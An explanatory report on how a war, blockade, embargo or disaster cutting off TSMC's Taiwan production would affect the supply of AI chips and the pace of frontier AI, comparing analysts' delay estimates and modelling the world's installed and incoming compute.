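# Would losing TSMC slow frontier AI, and is it cheaper to restrict a technology early or late?

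## TSMC's part in making AI chips, and the ways it could be lost

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. It started in 1987 in Hsinchu, Taiwan, and now makes nearly all the processors that developers use to train and run frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design most of those processors, but none of the four owns a fab (a chip factory) that could make them.

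A war, blockade, embargo or large earthquake that stopped TSMC's production in Taiwan would cut off most of the world's supply of new AI chips. Analysts disagree about how much this would slow AI development, and for how long. The world's dependence on TSMC also makes it a useful case for the older policy question of whether limiting a technology costs less early, before economies rely on it, or later, when its effects are clearer. The answers to both questions depend on who makes each part of an AI chip, and where.

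### One chip, from design to server

An AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models; Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. It starts as a design, a file that specifies where tens of billions of transistors go and how they connect. American companies lead at this step. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser et al., 2024), a joint study by Boston Consulting Group and the US chip industry's trade association, credits firms with US headquarters with 65% of the value added in designing logic chips (the kind that compute rather than store data) and 68% in design software and reusable circuit blocks in 2022. A design would survive anything that happened in Taiwan, but engineers tailor it to one foundry's process, so another foundry could not make the chip from the same file without changes.

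The foundry prints the design onto a silicon wafer in layers, over months. The finest layers need an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine (EUV machine), which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Foundries label each generation of their process in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a newer generation with more transistors in the same area, though the number no longer measures any part of the chip. Leading-edge chips are those made with the most advanced processes in volume production, now 2 and 3 nm. AI chips use these processes or slightly older ones. *AI chip components documentation*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists TSMC wafers of 3 to 5 nm as the source of the silicon in the four big designers' AI processors.

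TSMC had 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*, while Samsung had 6% and China's SMIC had 5%. The Taipei research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share at 72.5% for the second quarter, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market-research firm IDC, expects only 44% for the year, because IDC uses a broader definition of the industry that includes firms manufacturing their own designs. All three figures cover every type of chip, and TSMC's share of AI chips alone is far higher.

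An AI processor needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so it uses stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) placed beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make essentially all HBM. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scores each layer of the AI supply chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and three equal firms would score about 3,333. HBM scores 4,174, which implies that the largest firm has between about 45% and 57% of the market. Most HBM comes from South Korea, but Micron makes some in Taiwan, so a cut-off of Taiwan would also affect part of the memory supply.

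Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory into one working chip. TSMC calls its main version CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Akimitsu finds that a single firm does close to 90% of the advanced packaging that AI chips require, which gives a concentration index of 8,100 (90 squared). The index for the cloud companies that host most large training runs is 1,410.

CoWoS has been in short supply since 2023, according to TrendForce's analysis in I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*, and customers have turned to other packagers such as SPIL and Amkor. SPIL is also Taiwanese, so only part of that work leaves Taiwan. In mid-2025 DIGITIMES, a Taipei technology publication, thought the shortage was unlikely to last into 2026, when it expected worldwide capacity for CoWoS and similar techniques to be 1.3 million wafers a year. According to Zeng, TSMC alone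 has since raised its target to 125,000 wafers a month, or 1.5 million a year, yet Counterpoint Research still found demand exceeding supply in the third quarter of 2026. At the end of 2025 all of TSMC's advanced-packaging plants were in Taiwan, so wafers from its newer plants in Arizona still had to be packaged elsewhere to become AI chips.

Contract manufacturers then mount the chips on boards, add networking, power supplies and cooling, and ship racks of servers to data centres. Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do much of this work, but they also have plants outside Taiwan, including in Mexico and the United States. Server assembly is probably the easiest of these steps to move.

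### Why figures for Taiwan's share run from 62% to over 90%

Bloomberg Economics wrote in early 2026 that Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, puts the island's share of advanced capacity at over 90%. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body behind the Boston Consulting Group study, gave a figure of 92% in 2021. Varadarajan and colleagues later gave 69% for 2022.

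| Source | Taiwan's share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor Industry Association | 92% | Capacity below 10 nm, as reported in 2021 |
| Varadarajan and colleagues | 69% | Capacity below 10 nm, 2022 |
| Bloomberg Economics | 62% | Capacity for cutting-edge logic, 2024 |
| SemiAnalysis | Over 90% | "Advanced-node" capacity, late 2025 |
| Varadarajan and colleagues | 47% | Capacity below 10 nm, forecast for 2032 |

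Some of the spread comes from how each source defines an advanced chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) defines "advanced" as below 10 nm and "leading-edge" as 5 nm or smaller. The broader definition puts Samsung's 8 nm chips in the same class as TSMC's 3 nm chips. The count also depends on how the industry labels each process. Tom's Hardware points out that Intel contributed nothing to the 2022 figure because the industry still classed its "Intel 7" process as 10 nm. Once Intel's next process counts as below 10 nm, Taiwan's share will fall even if nothing in Taiwan has changed.

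Capacity is also a poor stand-in for output, because it measures how many wafers a fab could start each month, regardless of whether customers want them or how many of the resulting chips work. South Korea had 31% of capacity below 10 nm in 2022, nearly all of it Samsung's. Samsung's share of foundry revenue is now 6%, and Counterpoint Research says Samsung's newest process must yield more working chips before the company can win orders for advanced chips. The comparison is loose, since foundry revenue includes older chips and the dates differ, but it suggests that capacity figures overstate the position of TSMC's rivals. The 62% is a capacity figure too, although Bloomberg's wording makes it sound like output.

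Neither point explains the fall from 92% to 69%, because both figures measure capacity and use the same 10 nm cutoff. Samsung added advanced lines around that time, so part of the fall is probably real. Another part may reflect how the data were compiled. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compiles industry statistics, warns that commercial databases tend to overstate how much of a fab's capacity belongs to its smallest process. So few fabs are in the category that counting one or two of them differently could change the national shares a good deal.

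The higher figures are the better guide for AI chips, because Samsung and Intel account for much of the capacity outside Taiwan and the main AI designers hardly use it. The large exception is Huawei, whose AI chips come mostly from SMIC in China.

### Compute, and the difference between stock and flow

Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI models. Chips vary too much in power to be counted equally, so analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022. A newer chip that does two and a half times as much arithmetic per second counts as 2.5. The conversion is rough, because chips also differ in memory and in how well thousands of them work together.

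The compute stock is all the compute already installed, and the compute flow is what arrives in a given period. Suppose a company runs one million H100-equivalents and receives another 100,000 each month. A cut-off at TSMC would push its monthly deliveries towards zero once the chips already in transit had arrived. The company would keep training and serving models on the million it already has, apart from the few that fail each year. Most of the world's AI chips are outside Taiwan, so the immediate effect of a cut-off would be slower growth in compute.

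### What each kind of cut-off leaves standing

The mildest form of loss is an embargo, a legal ban on selling to particular buyers. The fabs keep running, the engineers stay, and everyone outside the ban can still buy. American export controls already work this way against some Chinese customers. Bloomberg Economics suggests that if China took control of Taiwan's chip industry, Washington might extend its export controls to the island. Beijing could also refuse to sell to American firms. A government can lift an embargo with a signature. Buyers would then wait for a place in the production queue and for the months it takes to make a wafer, a short delay for this industry.

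Under a quarantine, goods still move in and out of Taiwan, but slowly and with Beijing's consent. In the version Bloomberg Economics describes, China declares the air and waters around Taiwan subject to its customs rules, its coast guard stops some ships, and aircraft may have to declare their cargo or land in China first. Since the fabs would keep most of their supplies, chip exports could probably recover within weeks of the inspections ending.

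A full blockade also leaves the buildings and machines intact, but it stops chips from leaving and fuel, chemicals and spare parts from coming in. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy, and a fab needs power around the clock. Bloomberg Economics expects the world's chip inventories to run down within weeks. Recovery could start as soon as the blockade ended, but if the fabs had stood idle because they lacked inputs, restarting exports could take months. Bloomberg's model assumes a one-year blockade, mainly to make the scenarios comparable, though its analysts think someone would break or lift it much sooner. The amount of chip supply lost therefore depends heavily on whether the fabs can keep working at a reduced rate or have to shut down completely.

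War is the case in which the loss of TSMC's output may outlast the crisis by years. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to its industrial centres, and Bloomberg Economics considers that damage to the fabs may be unavoidable even if nobody aims at them. Power and water could fail. Engineers might leave or refuse to work under siege, and their knowledge is at least as hard to replace as the machines. According to SemiAnalysis, TSMC has more than 83,000 employees, and Taiwan has 87% of them and over 90% of the company's capacity. Bloomberg estimates that the fighting itself might last a few months, but a new fab can take five years or more to bring into production, according to Varadarajan and colleagues, even in peacetime with suppliers delivering normally. A war would also spread the shortage beyond Taiwan. In Bloomberg's scenario, China halts its own chip exports and shipping fails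 at Japanese and South Korean ports, which would put HBM at risk as well as processors.

An earthquake could fall almost anywhere on this scale. It could wreck equipment as a war could, but power, shipping and staff would mostly return within days or weeks, and other countries would try to help.

One kind of disruption can turn into another. A quarantine that Taiwan defies may become a blockade, and a blockade that the United States tries to break may become a war. Forecasts of a few months' delay and of several years' delay can both be reasonable if the forecasters have different events in mind.

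### Losing TSMC and limiting AI chips

A cut-off would affect other industries as well as AI. TSMC also makes the main processors for iPhones and most Android phones, and in 2022 Taiwan had 30% of world capacity for logic chips at 28 nm and older, the kind used in cars and household appliances. In Bloomberg Economics' blockade scenario, production of smartphones and other advanced electronics falls by 60%, and production in industries that use older chips, such as carmaking, falls by 30%.

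A restriction is a deliberate legal or agreed limit on making, selling or using a technology, and it can affect far fewer products than the loss of TSMC would. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. The other 88% or so went mostly into phones, computers and ordinary servers, though AI's share has very likely grown since. Cutting off advanced wafers would therefore disrupt many other products as well as AI chips. Governments that agreed to limit AI chips could instead restrict this packaging and memory, which are used almost entirely for AI. That would also affect some scientific supercomputers and networking equipment that use the same parts, but it would have almost no effect on phones and cars.

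## How long a delay analysts expect, and why they disagree

People cite figures from 20 months to 15 years for how long losing TSMC would delay AI, and some think a war over Taiwan might even bring advanced AI sooner. Most of the figures rest on a few paragraphs of reasoning in an interview or a forum thread. They also measure different things. The 15-year figure is the time the world's chip production would take to recover, and the 20-month figure is the time TSMC's rivals would need to catch up with it. Neither is a delay to AI itself, which could be shorter if developers got more out of the chips they already own.

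### A decade or more, because engineers are harder to replace than buildings

In 2022 Jordan Schneider, who runs a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, discussed the loss of Taiwan's chip industry with Eric Breckenfeld, director of technology policy at the Semiconductor Industry Association, and Hassan Khan, who holds a doctorate in engineering and public policy. Schneider gave the most drastic estimate in his introduction. He wrote that if war or an embargo destroyed the industry, replacing it would cost trillions of dollars, and world production would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years".

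Breckenfeld gave most of the reasoning. He asked listeners to imagine that Taiwan suddenly had no electricity. From that day everyone has only the chips they already own, so Google and Amazon stop adding servers and cloud computing stops growing. Khan added that no other country has spare capacity for advanced chips. The United States, Japan and South Korea start building fabs, which takes at least a few years. Even then, the new fabs might not achieve a high yield, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work. TSMC gets high yields from processes that every other company finds difficult, and it keeps its methods secret. In the worst case, the engineers who know these methods cannot leave Taiwan, and staff at the new fabs have to work them out again. Breckenfeld thought this would leave the industry at least a decade behind.

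TSMC's suppliers hold part of the knowledge. ASML and the American toolmaker Applied Materials keep their own engineers next to TSMC's fabs. Khan recalled a TSMC executive explaining why the company's centre would stay in Taiwan even if it built plants abroad. The executive said an engineer sent to solve a problem in Arizona would lose two days travelling and arrive jet-lagged, and that video calls were a poor substitute. Breckenfeld said rebuilding factories would be easier than retraining a whole workforce, which he called a generational effort.

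The argument about engineers is good, but it doesn't establish that production would stay at early-2000s levels for 15 years. Most of the world's capacity for older logic chips is outside Taiwan, so total output would fall back two decades only if fabs elsewhere stopped too. Schneider claimed in a reply to a reader that Samsung and Intel could not produce chips without Taiwanese inputs, which would take years to replace elsewhere. The 15-year figure depends more on this claim than on the argument about engineers, and he offered little evidence for it beyond a chart of Taiwan's share in various materials.

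Khan also thought there would be a lag, but probably one shorter than 15 years. He expected many Taiwanese engineers to find it hard to leave, but thought that suppliers' foreign staff would go and take their expertise to fabs in other countries. The discussion is also four years old, and TSMC has since started making advanced chips in Arizona, so some of its engineers are already using its methods outside Taiwan.

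### A few years, while production moves to Samsung

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders reached a shorter estimate in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023). They define transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work as cheaply as people do. One condition they say must hold for it to arrive by 2043 is that no war derails it. They expect an invasion of Taiwan would typically cut the TSMC output available for AGI drastically for many years. They say TSMC made all advanced AI chips at the time, so the invasion would delay AGI by years.

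A reader of the paper objected that this gave TSMC too much weight. Samsung had announced 3 nm chips before TSMC, admittedly with poor yields, and seemed to be only about one generation behind, with Intel about two. Nvidia had itself used Samsung for its newest GPUs until shortly before. (That was true of its gaming GPUs. The A100, its data-centre GPU of the same generation, came from TSMC.) The authors replied that they had never thought AGI impossible without TSMC. They expected a delay of "a handful of years", and gave the steps that would use up the time:

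1. Nvidia bids for capacity at Samsung.
2. Samsung finds out how far it can get out of its contracts with existing customers.
3. Engineers at both companies adapt Nvidia's designs to Samsung's process.
4. Samsung makes the masks (the stencils that carry a chip's pattern) and starts production.
5. The two companies fix the early manufacturing problems and raise the yield.
6. Samsung and others build new fabs, because Apple and TSMC's other customers need a new supplier too, until Nvidia gets back to its old volumes.

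Uncertainty about the war could slow the sixth step further. Companies may not want to pay for a fab if they fear the conflict will spread, or if they expect TSMC to resume production soon.

The first five steps restore some supply, but only the sixth restores the old amount. How much AI companies could get in the meantime depends on what they can pay. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought Nvidia would not outbid Apple, which stood to lose about $10 billion of profit a month without chips. Nvidia has since become the more profitable company, so that judgement is out of date. Its needs are also small compared with those of the phone and computer makers. If Samsung and Intel could make good AI processors at all, AI companies could probably buy a large part of their output, though somebody would still have to package the chips.

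In the paper's other, less hopeful scenario, Nvidia might be so large by 2035 that it already fills Samsung's fabs as well as TSMC's. It would then have nowhere to move its production if it lost TSMC.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, links to a report for the estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, but doesn't explain the method or what catching up means. The number is believable as a measure of TSMC's technical lead, because TSMC has brought out a new generation about every two to three years and Samsung and Intel are not far behind. It is much harder to believe as the time needed to replace TSMC's volume, because the world would need many new fabs and each would take years to build. Treating 20 months as the delay to AI assumes that rivals have the factories as well as the know-how.

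### Little or no delay, because of existing chips and wartime spending

Some people doubt that losing TSMC would slow AI much. They make two arguments, but neither has been defended in as much detail as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's argument.

One argument for a shorter delay is that enough compute is already installed. Developers could keep improving their methods on the machines they have, and could move chips from serving customers to training and research. If the installed compute is enough to reach some level of AI, losing TSMC would not prevent developers from reaching it.

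The other is that war would bring government money and urgency. The play-money prediction market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* was created to estimate whether the boost from massive military research would outweigh the damage to the chip industry. In December 2025, bettors put the chance that a war would bring AGI forward at 18%.

That number deserves little weight. Only a few hundred units of play money had been traded. The market's outcome depends on whether forecasters on another site, Metaculus, change their prediction of when AGI will arrive, so it will measure their opinions about the effect of a war. One participant remarked that nobody will be able to observe the world without the war. The remaining 82% also covers every outcome from no change to a delay of decades.

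A crash programme could help at least by pooling compute. Suppose a government merges five developers that have equal amounts of compute. The joint project would have five times as much as each developer had before. If each developer's compute had been doubling every year, that increase would equal 2.3 years of normal growth. But this gain can happen only once, and the chips would have to be diverted from their existing work, including work for paying customers.

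A commenter on *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* imagines an invasion in January 2027, before AI can do the work of expert programmers, and expects the US government to merge the leading American companies. He thinks the merged company would still reach the later stages of AI far behind schedule, because the next step would require about ten times as much compute and the company couldn't get it.

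The crash programme could also end well before the chip shortage did, since damaged fabs could take years to replace. A participant in the prediction market expected a war to be too short for military research to outweigh the disruption to chip supply. Governments may keep spending after a war, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after 1945, but money cannot quickly restore lost chip production.

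Government interest could even slow AI down. The LessWrong post predicts that if leaders came to see AI as decisive during a war, the two sides would attack each other's fabs and data centres, and that enough sabotage could delay AGI significantly. These attacks would destroy installed compute, and the first argument depends on that compute remaining available.

### What Anthropic tells investors

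Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, discussed the risk in the registration statement for its planned stock-market listing, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. In the passages that The Tribune quotes, the company says that a conflict, blockade, trade restriction or natural disaster affecting Taiwan could severely disrupt the world's supply of advanced chips. It says efforts to build enough capacity elsewhere, including in the United States, are at an early stage and may not reduce the risk much in the foreseeable future. The disruption could last for years, according to a longer quotation in *盤點風險 Anthropic點名台積斷鏈隱憂*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

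Companies have good reason to emphasize risks in such documents, because American securities law requires them to disclose material risks, and a company is harder to sue over a danger it has warned about. Anthropic's filing has more than 90 pages of risks and includes no probability for a Taiwan cut-off. The passages on Taiwan are therefore weak evidence of how likely a cut-off is or how many years of delay it would cause.

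Anthropic says that TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand and that Anthropic has not always had enough chips when it needed them. A company short of chips has little spare compute to fall back on. Anthropic also rents much of its compute from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which sell AI models of their own. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warns in its S-1 filing that such providers could favour their own products, including in access to computing capacity. If TSMC's supply were cut off, they would have a much stronger reason to do so, and a developer without its own data centres could fall behind even if the world had enough compute to keep AI advancing.

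Anthropic is less definite about how much compute it will need. 聯合新聞網's *Anthropic上市文件近百頁談風險 從台積電供應到AI威脅人類生存*, a second report on the Taiwanese site, quotes the company as saying that this depends on many factors that are hard to predict, including the pace of research and the amount of computing that training methods will require. Anthropic also lists buying too much compute among its risks. So one of the firms with the most at stake does not claim to know how closely its progress will follow its chip supply.

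### Forecasts that leave Taiwan out

Most forecasts of AI progress assume that chips will keep arriving. Models that extend past trends in compute generally don't account for the possibility of war. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives several examples from more detailed forecasts. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, China's leaders consider invading or blockading Taiwan only because America has more compute. The group's overall estimates of when advanced AI will arrive do not mention a conflict. In another group's scenario, China does not blockade the island until 2034, when it is responding to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects.

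The post objects that China might act for reasons unconnected with AI. It concedes that when many forecasters expected AI to take off in about 2027, they could reasonably ignore a war that started for other reasons. But the longer they expect AI to take, the more time there is for a war to come first. One of the *AI 2027* forecasters replied that the post had made the group's timelines sound longer than they were, and the post was reworded. The objection is weaker for anyone who expects the decisive advances before 2030.

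When the post appeared, bettors on the play-money site Manifold put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The author thought the first figure was perhaps a bit high, and neither figure seems to include a blockade. If an invasion has a 37% chance of happening and would delay AI by three years, a forecast that ignores it leaves out an average delay of about 1.1 years. If the invasion would delay AI by 15 years, the forecast leaves out about 5.5. This applies only to advances that would otherwise have come after the invasion, and the most likely single outcome would still be no delay.

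Forecasters may have avoided the subject because it is hard. The American research organisation RAND ran an exercise in which participants played through a crisis over Taiwan. Most of them did not know how much time and money an alternative supply of chips would take, according to RAND's report, *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*.

In April 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI considered how a long war in Iran might affect AI. He focused on how the war could interfere with making and using AI chips, because he treated compute as AI's main physical input and thought labour and data were much less exposed. He declined to guess at the war's longer-term indirect effects. The same method would suit Taiwan, but it would not settle the argument about crash programmes.

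### Where the estimates part

A simple model helps compare the three views. Suppose a cut-off lasts *T* years, during which AI advances at a fraction *s* of its normal speed, and some milestone is *M* years away at normal speed. If AI reaches the milestone before the cut-off ends, the delay is *M*(1/*s* − 1) years. Otherwise, it is *T*(1 − *s*) years.

If AI progresses at half speed during a cut-off, an advance that was two years away arrives a year and a half late with a three-year cut-off and two years late with a 15-year one. The longer cut-off adds only six months because AI reaches the advance after four years, while the shortage is still going on. For an advance ten years away, the same two cut-offs cause delays of a year and a half and seven and a half years. Much of the gap between Schneider's estimate and that of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore makes little difference to anyone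 who thinks the important advances are close. The model leaves out gradual recovery and assumes that the speed stays constant, so it is useful only for seeing which quantities matter.

Those quantities depend on the answers to three factual questions. The first is how much compute the world would lose, which sets how far *s* falls at the start. That loss depends on how quickly the stock was growing and how much of the new supply came through Taiwan. Those who expect little delay look at the chips already installed, while Breckenfeld looked at the new chips that would stop arriving.

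*T* is the time other producers would need to replace TSMC. Schneider estimates it at 15 years and the LessWrong post at 20 months. The estimates differ mainly over whether TSMC's rivals could keep working without Taiwan and how soon they could match both its technology and its volume.

The length of the delay depends on how much AI progress needs new chips. If developers can keep improving their methods on the machines they have, *s* stays close to one and even a long cut-off causes little delay. If each advance needs several times more compute than the last, *s* falls towards zero and progress nearly stops until the fabs can supply new chips. A crash programme that did speed up AI would push *s* above one.

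## How much computing power would stop arriving

By the end of 2025 the world had bought AI chips equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and about two-thirds of that computing power had arrived during the year. Because so much of it is new, within a year a cut-off would leave the world with far less compute than expected. But the leading developers probably use less than half of the installed compute, so how far they fell short would also depend on how much they could take from everyone else.

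### The size of the stock, and how fast it grows

Epoch AI's first public total, in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, was more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates its publication to 8 January 2026. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average power consumption. Epoch puts sales up to September 2025 at about 16 million, so the January total probably stopped around then. The later figure of 20 million runs to the end of 2025.

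Chip designers seldom publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from their revenue. It takes Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing products, splits it among chip models using what the company tells investors, and divides each part by an estimated price. As a check, Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China, while Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. For Google's chips, Epoch starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which arranges their production, and an estimate of what each chip costs to make.

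Most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be about 1.5 times too high or too low, and the estimates for Amazon's chips are the least reliable. The conversion to H100-equivalents also uses each chip's theoretical peak speed, which chips rarely reach in real use.

The growth rate has changed more than the total. Epoch AI's *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports that compute had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That average includes 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for chips and quarterly additions grew at roughly six times a year. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant, and Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its next generation of chips, Rubin.

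In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate holds throughout 2026, capacity will pass 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of December. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025.

### What a one-year or two-year cut-off would take away

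Suppose the stock of computing power is 100 today and has been growing 3.3 times a year. A year ago it was about 30, so 70 arrived in the past 12 months. Now suppose a cut-off reduces deliveries to a tenth of last year's for one year. Only 7 arrive, and the stock ends the year at 107 instead of 330. At the normal growth rate, it would have reached 107 in about three weeks, so the cut-off has set it back by about 11 months.

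If the stock normally grows by a factor of *g* each year, and a cut-off of *T* years reduces yearly deliveries to a fraction *f* of those in the year before it, the stock ends at 1 + *fT*(1 − 1/*g*) times its starting size. The setback in years is *T* − ln(1 + *fT*(1 − 1/*g*))/ln *g*.

| Length of cut-off | Yearly deliveries, compared with last year's | Growth in stock over the cut-off, if *g* = 3.3 | Setback if *g* = 3.3 | Setback if *g* = 2.5 |
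|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 10% | 7% | 11 months | 11 months |
| One year | 30% | 21% | 10 months | 10 months |
| Two years | 10% | 14% | 23 months | 23 months |
| Two years | 30% | 42% | 20 months | 20 months |

These are illustrations rather than forecasts. They assume that growth was steady beforehand, that deliveries drop at once and stay flat, that no chips wear out, and that the old growth rate returns on the day the cut-off ends. The last assumption is reasonable for an embargo but much too optimistic for a war that wrecks the fabs, because the setback would keep growing while other producers replaced the lost fabs.

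The growth rate of the compute stock has almost no effect on the setback in months. If deliveries nearly stop for a year, the stock ends up nearly a year behind, however fast it was growing before. But the growth rate does affect how much compute is missing. After a one-year cut-off at 10%, the world would have about 32% of the compute it expected if the stock had been growing 3.3 times a year, and 42% if it had been growing 2.5 times a year.

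Deliveries in the coming year would have been 3.3 times last year's, so a tenth of last year's deliveries is only 3% of what buyers were expecting. That is about Huawei's share of the market. Voronoi's *Ranked* gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025 as 2.96 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google, 226,000 from AMD, 221,000 from Amazon and 132,000 from Huawei. So the 10% case is roughly a world in which only Huawei's chips keep coming, and most of those would probably stay in China. In the 30% case, about 9% of the expected supply would still arrive, and outside China most of that would have to come from TSMC's rivals or its plants abroad.

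### Chips in transit, and chips that wear out

Epoch estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation, because it takes one or two quarters to install chips and get them working after a sale. Some of the rest may still have been with server makers, since Nvidia can count a sale before the cloud company takes delivery.

If a cut-off had begun that day, installing those remaining chips would have raised the running total by between a quarter and two-thirds. For three to six months, developers would have noticed little change in how fast their compute grew. The pipeline would mostly postpone the shortage, because chips made once production resumed would take just as long to install. Faster installation could help a little. The cloud company CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to a few weeks during 2025. If a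 blockade trapped chips in Taiwan's fabs and packaging plants, nobody could use them.

Existing chips would also wear out during a cut-off. Epoch estimates that AI chips typically last three to six years, though people in the industry dispute the figure. Epoch doesn't subtract retired chips from its total, because old chips are a small part of a fast-growing stock. That total would become less reliable in a long cut-off, when the stock would grow more slowly.

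A harsh assumption is that every chip stops working after exactly three years. With past growth of 3.3 times a year, a one-year cut-off would then remove about 7% of the working stock, cancelling the 7% that arrives in the 10% case. A two-year cut-off would remove about 28%, twice what arrives over those two years. After three years, every chip bought before the cut-off would have stopped working. If chips last six years instead, the two-year loss is under 1%.

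The longer lifetime is probably the better guide, at least at first. Operators sometimes replace working chips with newer ones that do more with the same electricity, and they would stop if they couldn't buy the newer ones. Failures are harder to avoid. If 5% of chips broke for good each year, a stock that received 7% in new ones would grow by only 2%. For a cut-off of a year or two, neither effect changes the result by more than a few months unless chips are very short-lived. Over Schneider's 15 years, nearly all of today's stock would wear out, and AI would depend on chips other factories had made.

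### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the most, about a quarter of the total, thanks to the chips it designs itself. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were then using for research, training and serving customers combined.

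| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The estimate for OpenAI has the best evidence. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how that converts into chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's spending on cloud computing gives almost the same answer, 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much capacity Anthropic had. For Google and Meta, the main difficulty is working out how much of the parent company's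 compute goes to the AI lab.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38% of the running stock if that was 16 million, or about half if it was 12 million. The rest is used to serve Google's cloud customers, choose the advertisements and posts that Google and Meta show people, and run smaller developers' models. Some goes to image generation, biology and robotics.

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes an Epoch estimate that Chinese companies held about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or machines they use abroad.

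### Could the leading developers take compute from other users?

A cut-off might set frontier AI back less than the total stock of compute, mainly because a leading developer could gain a larger share of that stock. A developer whose share rose from 10% to 40% would have four times as much compute, even if no new chips arrived. At its usual growth rate of 3.3 times a year, the total stock takes about 14 months to quadruple. The larger share would therefore more than make up for a one-year cut-off, and would leave the developer about nine months behind after a two-year one.

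That comparison somewhat overstates how much reallocation would help, because the leading developers' compute has been growing faster than the total stock. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, so a fourfold increase from reallocation would equal 12 months of its recent growth. That would roughly offset a one-year cut-off, or about half of a two-year one.

Finding the chips would have been difficult. If the running stock at the end of 2025 was 16 million H100-equivalents, OpenAI had about 11% of it and would have needed another 4.7 million to reach 40%. The other four developers in the table had only 4.4 million between them, so even taking all of their chips would not have been enough. Taking the chips from users outside the five instead would have required nearly half of what those users had. In either case, everyone except OpenAI would have gone from a combined 90% of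 the compute to 60%, losing a third of what they had. Cloud customers would have lost capacity they had paid for, and Google and Meta would have had to give up some of the computing behind their advertising.

Smaller transfers already happen. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone equals about a quarter of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Anthropic is paying up to $15 billion a year, more than twice its reported spending on cloud computing in 2025. In a cut-off the price would be even higher, and some owners might keep their chips for their own models, as Anthropic warned investors.

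A government could order the transfer instead. The merger described earlier joined five equal developers. Pooling the compute of the real five would have produced about three and a half times what OpenAI had alone, a gain equal to about a year of growth. The American government would be well placed to try this because so much of the hardware is on its territory.

A developer that reached 40% of the world's compute could not quadruple its share again, because even taking every other user's compute would multiply it by only 2.5. The five developers already account for more than a third of the total, so they could not all quadruple their shares.

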